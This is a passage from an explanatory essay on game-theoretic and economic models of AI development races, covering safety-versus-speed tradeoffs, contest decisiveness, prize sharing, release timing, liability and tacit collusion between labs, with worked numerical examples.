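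Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so choosing a lower safety level can decide the race.

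Each team also has a level of enmity, *e*, which measures how bad it considers losing. The scale runs from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity represents the winner's prize here, although it can include dislike or distrust of the rival as well as money.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it takes only 20 percent of the possible precautions. If it took more, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Setting μ at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

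| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity makes up for going from two teams to five. But a two-team race at full enmity is still very dangerous.

Knowing a rival's position can increase the risk. If two teams at full enmity did not know even their own capabilities, the risk would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because weak teams take the most chances and are less likely to win in a larger field. At half enmity with μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. With μ at 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 percent to 72 percent, so extra teams help only where the race was already fairly safe.

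The results on information depend on the highest score always winning, however small the margin. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins. Two rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut more corners if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always decide the race. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer.

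Emery and colleagues also consider the case in which the losing lab's system can cause a disaster. This raises the risk, partly because the loser tends to be the weaker lab that cut more corners on safety, and partly because each lab relies on the other's precautions. The result matters for any market in which the runner-up keeps operating, including a stable duopoly, where either of two powerful systems could go wrong however friendly the competition.

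### Racing at a loss

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms shift toward speed as more of them join the race, even if the industry's total supply of chips and researchers stays fixed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but firms still race.

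A firm that drops out of the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. Suppose the firm that achieves AGI gains $100 billion if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the winner's expected payoff is $80 billion minus $60 billion, or $20 billion. If extra competitors push the risk to 30 percent, the expected payoff is $70 billion minus $90 billion, a loss of $20 billion. But a firm expects to lose $90 billion if a rival wins at that risk, so each firm would still rather win than lose, even though all of them would prefer that nobody achieved AGI.

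A rule that slows every firm can be worth more to a firm than its own chance of winning the race. The economists suggest this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race, according to a research summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

The effect of extra computing power also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They also lower the risk of catastrophe in a market small enough for AGI to be worth having, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but they raise that risk in a more crowded market. A government that restricted chips without considering the number of firms could therefore make a concentrated market more dangerous. One combination the economists favor is limiting the number of competitors and then supporting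 those that remain.

They also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a developer would normally make the race worse, but a cautious one offers a safer route to AGI and can encourage private firms to slow down. The same goes for a private firm that commits to moving carefully, as long as its rivals believe it. Gan's model is an attempt to estimate how much the other firms would slow down.

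### Gan's model step by step

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose.

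Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. A slower lab is exposed to danger for more months, but this reduction is large enough that the safety knowledge it gains outweighs the extra exposure.

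A lab's payoff is three quantities multiplied together:

(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (*B* + *p*Π)

*B* is what the lab is worth whether it wins or loses, Π is the winner's prize, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff.

The chance of winning depends on arrival dates. If lab *n* arrives in month *Tₙ*, its chance is

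*pₙ* = e^(−κ*Tₙ*) / (the sum of e^(−κ*T*) over all the labs)

Economists call this a logit contest. The number κ measures how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning, from zero, where every lab has the same chance regardless of speed, to very high values, where the first lab to arrive nearly always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied.

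Now suppose one of *N* labs considers arriving a month later. Let *V* be the amount by which total hazard would fall if all the labs took an extra month. One lab alone lowers it by only *V*/*N*. That lab pays the full cost of its own delay, which is *r*, the monthly discount rate, plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* for its poorer odds of winning. Here π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to earn together. Comparing the benefit with the cost, and multiplying both by *N*, shows that the lab accepts the delay only if

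*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just *r*, because all the labs slow down together. The whole reduction in hazard then counts, and no lab falls behind the others.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize that makes up half of the total stakes, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The 7.5 points come from the contest. All the results below assume that three labs racing at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

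| Market | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
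| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Removing one of three labs lowers the hurdle from 8.3 percent to 5.0 percent. Halving the contest's decisiveness, κ, instead lowers it to 4.5 percent. Halving the prize's share of the stakes has the same effect as halving κ, because the hurdle depends on the two only through their product.

In the formula, a duopoly's risk also depends on the size of the prize. If two labs compete in a contest half as decisive as the baseline, their hurdle is 2.75 percent a month, which corresponds to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If the contest is twice as decisive as the baseline, the hurdle is 9.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe is about 80 percent. By this formula, the ordinary three-lab market is safer than a duopoly with a winner-take-all prize but far riskier than a duopoly with a modest one.

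A market with only one lab has a hurdle of *r*, the same as under a common rule, and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Going from one lab to two raises that risk by 47 percentage points, while going from two to three adds only 22. On these numbers, a duopoly lacks most of the safety advantage of a single winner, but a winner would have that advantage only if it had no rival left to fear.

The danger is difficult to divide between the prize and each lab's disregard for harm to the others, because the two multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs first start counting all the hazard that their own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

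### One careful lab, and labs that publish everything

If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond as they like, those two cut research from 50 percent of their computing to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The lab that slows down also gives up much of its own chance of winning.

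When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do not always slow down too. They become more likely to win, which gives each of them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make an extra month's lead more valuable. Gan finds that when the race is nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize divided by *B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With four labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times *B*. With two labs, *N*(*N* − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down at least a little. This advantage of a duopoly does not depend on the prize being small.

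Open research could remove the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all have the same knowledge and finish at the same time. No lab could improve its odds of winning by going faster, and each would bear the extra risk its work created in every lab's systems. In the model, the labs then voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule would set.

This result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that waits three months to publish keeps a three-month head start, and one that withholds its best methods is still racing in secret. Developers of today's open-weight models usually don't fully explain how they trained them or promise to share their next advance. Publication would also help foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

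### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability research, then calculated how decisive the contest must be (κ) to make them do so. He did not measure κ from AI sales, so the importance of the contest in his results comes partly from his assumption. The formula supports the direction of the results better than it supports 53 or 49 percent as forecasts.

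The 75 percent starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes a fast takeoff with little safety work. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 percent, a shared rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted last, an average of 44 percent. On average, the larger problem becomes that labs ignore the harm they cause to other labs, which a smaller prize does not fix.

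If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs settle on 50 percent research, because they would go faster than that even without a contest. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimated chance of very bad outcomes is 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher, but many researchers may still put the starting risk below the range this calibration covers.

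Safety effort stays at 5 percent of computing unless Gan changes it for every lab at once. Raising it to 25 percent lowers the racing risk from 75 percent to about 54 percent, even though the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, increasing research from 50 percent of computing to 75 percent. The White House accord's audits could lower risk in this way without slowing the race.

Holding safety effort constant also leaves out the strongest argument for having several labs, which is that competitors may expose each other's faults and push each other to test more. If they do, a lone lab might spend 1 percent on safety where three labs would each spend 5 percent. Gan's single lab still spends 5 percent, so its low risk comes entirely from taking longer. A fair comparison between one lab and two would have to allow for the single lab becoming careless as well as slow.

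In the model, customers pay nothing for the computing power they get, so a lab loses no revenue when it moves chips from customers to research. If customers paid, labs would have a reason to race less, unless losing the lead also meant losing the sales that pay for the next data center. Labs would also have a reason to prevent accidents that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accidents, because safety is often hard to separate from quality. But it also finds that labs neglect research on catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Adding paying customers to the model would therefore lower the predicted risk of ordinary failures more than the risk of catastrophes.

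How hazard is modeled matters most when comparing different numbers of labs. In the baseline, three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two working at that pace, because each accounts for a third of the industry's hazard instead of half. Gan also tries giving every lab the same fixed hazard, so that each new lab adds to the total. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month with two labs, peaks at 8.3 with three, and falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five.

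In this version, a lab in a five-lab market races exactly as hard as one in a duopoly, but the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as large because there are five labs instead of two. In the cases that Gan calculates, more labs still mean more danger. Above three labs, though, the danger grows because there are more dangerous systems, even as each lab slows down when others join.

The labs also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot relax when far ahead, as they can in Harris and Vickers, or punish a rival for speeding up, as they might in a repeated game.

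### Sharing the prize

If a large prize makes labs race, sharing it should slow them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) works out how much sharing that would take. The model has two countries deciding when to deploy AGI, but the same payoffs could describe two labs.

AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has a probability of *q*. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. The one who deploys first pays an investment cost *I* and gets the larger part of *V*, while the other gets a share *S*. Their expected payoffs are:

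- Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so however large it is, it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*).

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player $100 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. Each player would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than $2 trillion, but the leader expects a net gain only if AGI is worth more than $102 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Doubling the cost of disaster raises the top of the region to $202 trillion but deters nobody.

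The problem gets worse when a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it believes that its AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 45 percent, going first appears to save it 5 percent of $100 trillion, or $5 trillion. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of several labs who say they must be at the frontier because others would be less careful.

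The cancellation depends on somebody deploying now. A player who expects the rival to wait can wait too, which raises the chance of a safe AGI for both. Tan contrasts his result with a model from RAND, an American research institute, in which two players decide beforehand whether to accelerate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. In models where rivals choose launch dates, the outcome also depends on what each expects the other to do.

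In Tan's model, the follower's share *S* separates a winner-take-all market from an even duopoly. As *S* approaches one half, leading stops being worth a risk. For players to deploy no earlier than would be best for the two of them together, *S* must be at least

(1 − *q*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*)

If a disaster would cost ten times the investment and the chance of safety is 50 percent, the runner-up needs at least 5/11 of the total prize. Two labs that divide $110 billion into $60 billion for the leader and $50 billion for the runner-up would just meet that threshold. If a disaster would cost a hundred times the investment, the runner-up needs 49.5 percent, or about $54.5 billion. A stable duopoly can give the runner-up much less than that, even if both firms survive comfortably.

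Labs could also agree to share the prize in advance. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a lab commits to donating a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner donates a share τ, enmity shrinks to

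*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

where *d* measures how little the labs value the donations. At *d* = 0, a donated dollar is as good to them as one they keep, and at *d* = 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster. If *d* is zero, pledging half of the prize halves the enmity. In the two-team race with full enmity, that would lower the risk of disaster from 67 percent to 42.

Pledging everything removes the incentive to cut corners, because there is nothing left to win. Labs may still gain by agreeing to this. In a two-lab example with half enmity and a 23 percent risk of disaster, Bova and colleagues find that both labs expect to do better under a full pledge if *d* is at most about 0.4, because the added safety is worth more to them than the profits they give up. Labs are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

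Each lab would prefer that only its rivals sign, so the clause could be designed to take effect only once all the labs have signed. Labs usually still prefer to keep the clause after learning who is ahead, except when the leader is so far ahead that it could already be fully safe without losing its lead. The clause would then cost the leader money without benefiting it. Enforcement is a bigger worry, because a lab with profits large enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to ignore it.

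Splitting revenue evenly would also leave much of the winner's prize intact if the labs are racing for control of the most powerful model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that we should assume the people running the labs believe that winning the race to AGI means deciding humanity's future. A lab can give away most of its profits and still keep that control.

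## Releasing early or waiting for the rival to go first

After training a model, a lab must decide when to release it. It can learn about dangerous faults from its own tests, from its own customers after release, or from a rival's customers if the rival releases first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model how firms choose among these three sources, starting with a firm that has no rival.

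### A firm with no rival

The model has two periods. The firm can launch its product in the first period, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to launch in the second. Its choice depends on four numbers:

- λ, the chance that the product is unsafe
- *L*, the firm's liability, or what it must pay if the product causes a disaster
- β, the share of unsafe products that the test catches (it never fails a safe one)
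- δ, how much the second period counts compared with the first

An unsafe product always causes a disaster in the period it launches, and the firm can then withdraw it.

Suppose a safe product earns $10 billion a period, the chance that it is unsafe is 20 percent, and a disaster would cost the firm $50 billion. In units of one period's profit, *L* is 5. The expected return on an early launch in the first period alone is

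*E* = (1 − λ) − λ*L* = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

or a loss of $2 billion. An early launch can still pay, because the firm learns whether the product is safe and goes on selling it only if it is. If both periods count equally (δ = 1), the firm expects $8 billion in sales profit in each period and $10 billion in liability, which leaves $6 billion.

If the firm waits and its test is perfect, it loses the first period's sales but never causes a disaster, so it expects $8 billion. If the test catches only half of unsafe products, the firm expects $3 billion from waiting. It does better to launch early if the test catches less than 80 percent of them. So even a monopolist may test its product on the public if its own tests are poor.

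Whether this suits society depends on the liability. Let *D* be the total harm from a disaster and *C* the benefit to customers from a safe product, both in units of the firm's profit. The monopolist makes the choice that is best for society if

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

For example, if customers gain $20 billion a period on top of the firm's $10 billion, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay a third of the harm. If a disaster costs society $150 billion, the firm should therefore be liable for $50 billion. Charging it the full $150 billion would make it too cautious. If its test caught half of unsafe products, the firm would never launch, even though an early launch would be worth $18 billion to society.

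### Two firms with a perfect test

Suppose two firms have similar products. If they launch together, they split the customers and any liability equally. If only one launches early and its product is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market after the other arrives. This share is more than half because of switching costs and the feedback from users and AI-assisted research. If *k* is just above one half, the two firms will share the market whoever goes first, while a *k* close to 1 means the market is winner-take-all.

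The two products may also have the same faults. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where one product's safety reveals nothing about the other's, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

which comes to 72 percent if λ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5.

With a perfect test, an early launch teaches the firms nothing that they couldn't learn by waiting. Each expects $4.4 billion if both wait and $3.4 billion if both launch early. But a firm that launches alone also gains a head start, worth

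δ × (chance that both are safe) × (*k* − ½)

The head start has value only when both products are safe, because a firm whose test finds a fault never enters the market. The outcome depends on *k*:

| Share the first mover keeps | Value of the head start | Profit from launching alone | Profit from waiting while the rival launches | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.16 billion | $4.56 billion | $2.24 billion | Both launch early |
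| 70% | $1.44 billion | $3.84 billion | $2.96 billion | Both launch early or both wait |
| 60% | $0.72 billion | $3.12 billion | $3.68 billion | Both wait |

At 80 percent, a firm earns more by launching early whatever its rival does, so both launch and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. At 70 percent, each firm would rather do what it expects the other to do, whether that is waiting or launching. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to fear of missing out.

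In general, both firms launch early if the head start is worth more than the first-period loss, here $2 billion, and both wait if the head start is worth less than half of that loss. In this example, both firms are sure to wait if the first mover keeps less than about 64 percent of the market, and sure to launch early if it keeps more than about 78 percent. Two firms can therefore still rush unless the first-mover advantage is small enough.

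The fear of missing out depends on how the model divides liability. Two firms that launch together each pay half as much for a disaster as a firm that launches alone, because each has half the customers. This is reasonable if harm grows with the number of users, but an AI system that helps one terrorist make a weapon may do as much damage with 10 million users as with 20 million. If every unsafe product cost its maker the full $50 billion, a firm whose rival had launched would lose $3.8 billion by launching too instead of waiting. At a *k* of 80 percent, one firm would then launch early and the other would wait.

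### Why the right liability does not stop the rush

If customers gain $20 billion a period and a disaster costs society $150 billion, the $50 billion liability in this example already satisfies the rule for a monopolist. A monopolist with a perfect test would wait, which is also best for society. Two firms with a *k* of 80 percent still launch early, which leaves society $6 billion worse off than waiting would. The liability makes each firm take account of harm to outsiders, but each still gains by taking customers from its rival, which doesn't raise their combined profits.

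A liability of about $62 billion would make both firms wait. But a higher liability can also stop firms from launching worthwhile products when their tests are imperfect. Choi and colleagues instead favor making the firms' technology more varied and reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models. Where these measures are not enough, they see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

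Liability gives a firm some reason to wait, because a firm that waits doesn't have to pay for a disaster its rival causes. In Tan's model, both players suffer the disaster no matter who deploys. A charge on the leader alone could also deter a launch in that model, but eliminating the suicide region would require a charge equal to both players' combined losses. If each stood to lose $100 trillion, the charge would be $200 trillion, more than any company could pay.

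### Similar technology

Firms are more likely to rush when their products' risks are more closely related. If *k* stays at 80 percent and the two products' risks are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent. The head start is then worth $1.92 billion, slightly less than the $2 billion loss from launching alone, so the firms could both wait. If the products always share the same faults, the chance that both are safe rises to 80 percent and the head start is worth $2.4 billion, so both firms rush.

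A firm gains from releasing first only if its rival also has a safe product. If the rival's product is unsafe, the firm gets every customer without rushing. Frontier labs train models in similar ways, so a fault in one lab's model may well exist in another's. Likewise, if one lab's model is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too, which gives both labs more reason to hurry. Two nearly identical labs could therefore be more prone to rushed releases than two labs with different technical approaches.

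### Letting the rival take the risk

Closely related risks can also have the opposite effect, since one firm's launch then shows the other whether its own product is safe. Suppose the products always share the same faults, each firm's test catches 75 percent of unsafe products, a disaster costs $60 billion, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. Each firm then expects the following profit:

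| | Rival launches early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches early | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Firm waits | $3.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait, even though each would earn more if both launched. If the test caught only 60 percent of unsafe products, one firm would launch and the other would wait. The firm that waited would earn $3.2 billion, four times as much as the firm that launched, despite getting the smaller share of the market.

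Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms launch later than would maximize their joint profits, but such free-riding can be useful when the danger is a catastrophe. In this example, launching early carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, and waiting lowers it to about 9 percent. If customers gain $20 billion a period, society is better off waiting when a disaster would cost more than about $213 billion, and launching early when it would cost less. More generally, if the two periods count equally and the harm is large enough, society does best when neither firm launches early.

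Part of the remaining risk comes from secrecy. A firm whose test missed a fault launches its product even if its rival found it, because the rival keeps its result private. If the firms shared results and their tests missed faults independently, they would together catch 94 percent of unsafe products. Each would then expect $3.6 billion from waiting, more than from launching together.

Whether the firms rush or hold back also depends on how dangerous the product is. In their general analysis, Choi and colleagues set a firm's liability for a disaster equal to one period's profit. If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, a rush is possible when the chance that the product is unsafe is between 50 and about 62 percent. Between 62 and 73 percent, firms may wait for each other, and above 73 percent no firm launches early. These percentages are high because the assumed liability is so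 small. With a larger liability, firms would become cautious at much lower risk.

Better tests make waiting more valuable, but firms will still rush to launch if the first-mover advantage is large enough. In such a market, launching early may be the best joint choice for the two firms when their tests are poor, but it becomes the wrong joint choice once the tests improve.

### Choosing a release date

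Real labs can release at any time, not just in one of two periods. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) lets two firms choose any release date while their models gradually improve. If each unit of time in the numerical example is a year, a model reaches 63 percent of its full quality after one year and 86 percent after two. A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years. With two firms, the first release comes after about nine months if the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, under five months if it keeps 70 percent, and under three months if it keeps 80 percent.

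These dates support the view that a bigger first-mover advantage brings earlier, less finished releases. Adding a third firm makes the first release even earlier and less finished. If the first mover keeps 70 percent and the other two split the rest, the first release comes after about two months, instead of nearly five with two firms.

Two of Qi's other conclusions don't follow from the model. Qi concludes that both firms release on the same early date, but at that date a firm would earn more by waiting to finish its product than by taking half the market, so the equations imply one early release and one late one. Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period would backfire by making firms submit worse models sooner. But in the equations, the waiting period reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same proportion, so firms would submit the same models at the same time, and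 the public would get them later.

Price competition could also change the timing. The basic model of Choi and colleagues leaves it out, but an extension lets profits fall slightly whenever both firms are selling. Launching early then becomes less attractive to each firm, but it can become even less attractive to the two jointly, so they may rush against their common interest in more situations. With a perfect test, price competition only helps prevent such rushing. If it cut profits by 10 percent in the example where the first mover keeps 80 percent, the head start would be worth $1.94 billion, less than the $2 billion loss, and it would become possible for both firms to wait.

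### When a release cannot be undone

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. A lab can do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but not with an open-weight model that people have already copied. Supporting open-weight models may therefore reduce the first-mover advantage but make mistakes permanent.

If the monopolist in the first example couldn't withdraw its product, an unsafe one would do harm in both periods. Launching early would go from gaining the firm $6 billion to losing it $4 billion. The firm would then prefer to wait however poor its test was, because learning of a fault from customers is useful only if the firm can act on it. The two rushing firms would also stop hurrying, since each would expect to pay at least $5 billion more, far more than it gained by launching early.

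This protection works only if firms pay. Suppose a company would go bankrupt after paying $30 billion. It then expects a $2 billion profit in the first period, so it launches early with or without a rival, however large or permanent the harm to everyone else.

Economists who study the best pace of adoption for society also consider it important whether a release can be undone. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning from real-world use is generally a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if society can reverse the adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual while society learns about the risks. They also find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly when the potential damage is large and grows with the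 technology's productivity.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that nobody can scale back. Scaling it up slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a firm can scale the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. This policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the firm knows more than the regulator and bears less of the harm than society does.

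A lab can also release a model to some people before others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the product. For models that can help both attackers and defenders, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, recommend giving defenders access first. The lab has to weigh that protection against the sales it loses by delaying the full release, and it loses more when a rival could use the delay to take its customers permanently.

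Choi and colleagues also assume that a disaster removes only the product that caused it, so the other firm stays in business and may even get the whole market. This assumption fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that would ruin both firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider a disaster that would end both firms' profits. They find that a high enough risk can lead both firms to hold back without regulation, provided each can see and respond to what the other is doing.

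## When two rivals can hold each other back

Firms that compete in the same market year after year can restrain each other without a formal agreement, because a firm that breaks an understanding today can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Economists worked out when this threat is strong enough to work by studying firms that keep prices high.

Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product at the price a monopolist would charge, and together earn $10 billion a period. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole $10 billion for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and from then on nobody makes a profit. Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. A firm that keeps its price up earns $10 billion divided by *n* in every period. Over time, that is worth at least as much as cheating if

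δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold for δ is 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. If δ is 0.75 and there are two firms, cooperation is worth $20 billion to each, while cheating would gain either one $10 billion. With five firms, cooperation is worth only $8 billion to each, so they cheat to gain the $10 billion.

A period here is the time that rivals take to notice cheating and respond. At an interest rate of 10 percent, δ is 0.91 even if they take a whole year, which would be high enough for eleven firms to cooperate. Impatience alone therefore rarely rules out cooperation. But meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. If every firm expects the others to cut prices, each does best by cutting its own, however patient it is.

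### From prices to speed limits

Two labs could use the same kind of threat to keep each other from racing, but cheating would be harder to detect than in a price agreement. Customers will tell a firm when its rival has cut its price, while a lab can train a model for months before anyone outside knows. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods, the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two firms that take three periods to notice cheating need a discount factor of at least 0.79, almost as high as the 0.80 required for five firms that notice after one.

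Punishment may also come too late. A firm that loses customers to a rival's price cut can win them back by cutting its own prices, but a lab that secretly builds an AI that is better at AI research may gain a permanent lead. Racing in response to a breach would also raise the chance of a disaster that ruins both labs, so a lab considering cheating may doubt that its rival would respond at all.

In one respect, though, a speed limit between labs is easier to keep than a price agreement between firms, because a lab that secretly speeds up also increases the danger to itself.

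### Experiments on group size

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of firms affects cooperation in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). Players acted as firms in fixed groups of two to five and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more a group produced in total, the lower the price. For example, if the price is $100 minus total output and each unit costs $1 to make, the firms maximize their joint profit by producing 49.5 units between them. If each firm instead maximizes its own profit in that round, two firms produce 66 units in total and four produce 79.2.

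Pairs showed some restraint, producing less than selfish firms would. Groups of three produced about as much as selfish firms would. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell close to cost.

Later work mostly agrees. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. Collusion without an explicit agreement was lower with three firms than with two, and lower still with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several more experiments with the same pattern, both where firms choose quantities and where they choose prices. It also notes an exception that matters for companies, an experiment in which the difference between two and three firms was not statistically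 significant among the managers who took part.

More time does not seem to help larger groups collude. One experiment found that players who began by competing fiercely colluded more and more over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the selfish level throughout.

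*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that communication raised profits in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized ones. Pairs can often collude without it. By analogy, formal talks would increase restraint more among four labs than between two.

The experiments suggest that labs would find it much harder to hold back in a group of four than in a pair, even if all of them are patient enough to cooperate. Part of the reason may be fear of being cheated. If a lab thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to keep its word, it has a 90 percent chance of not being cheated when it has one rival, but only a 66 percent chance when it has four rivals. The experiments also made cooperation easier in some ways, since players could easily survive being cheated and no one could win the market forever.

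### Two firms that can stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each advances at full speed until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

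Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. As the technology advances, the hazard eventually exceeds the rate at which a firm could raise its profit by continuing while its rival stood still. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too, so neither goes any further. The same reasoning works with more than two firms. At least one firm always goes at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never made any progress, which is roughly as far as a monopolist would go.

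One example includes the winner's prize, which is the market share that a lead brings. If the unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year. A firm's own progress raises the profit available to it at a rate of 30 percent a year, before any change in its market share.

| Market share of a firm that is a year ahead | Latest point at which the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
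|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 62% | 2.5 years | 58% |
| 73% | 3.5 years | 78% |

If the two firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop after one year in all three cases. Without one, they stop that early only when a lead brings no extra customers. In the last row, they could stop after as little as 1.9 years, with a 44 percent chance of disaster, but in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both continue to the latest point. The hazards are illustrative and very high, but the example shows that two firms can stop at a definite point that is far too late, even when they observe each other perfectly.

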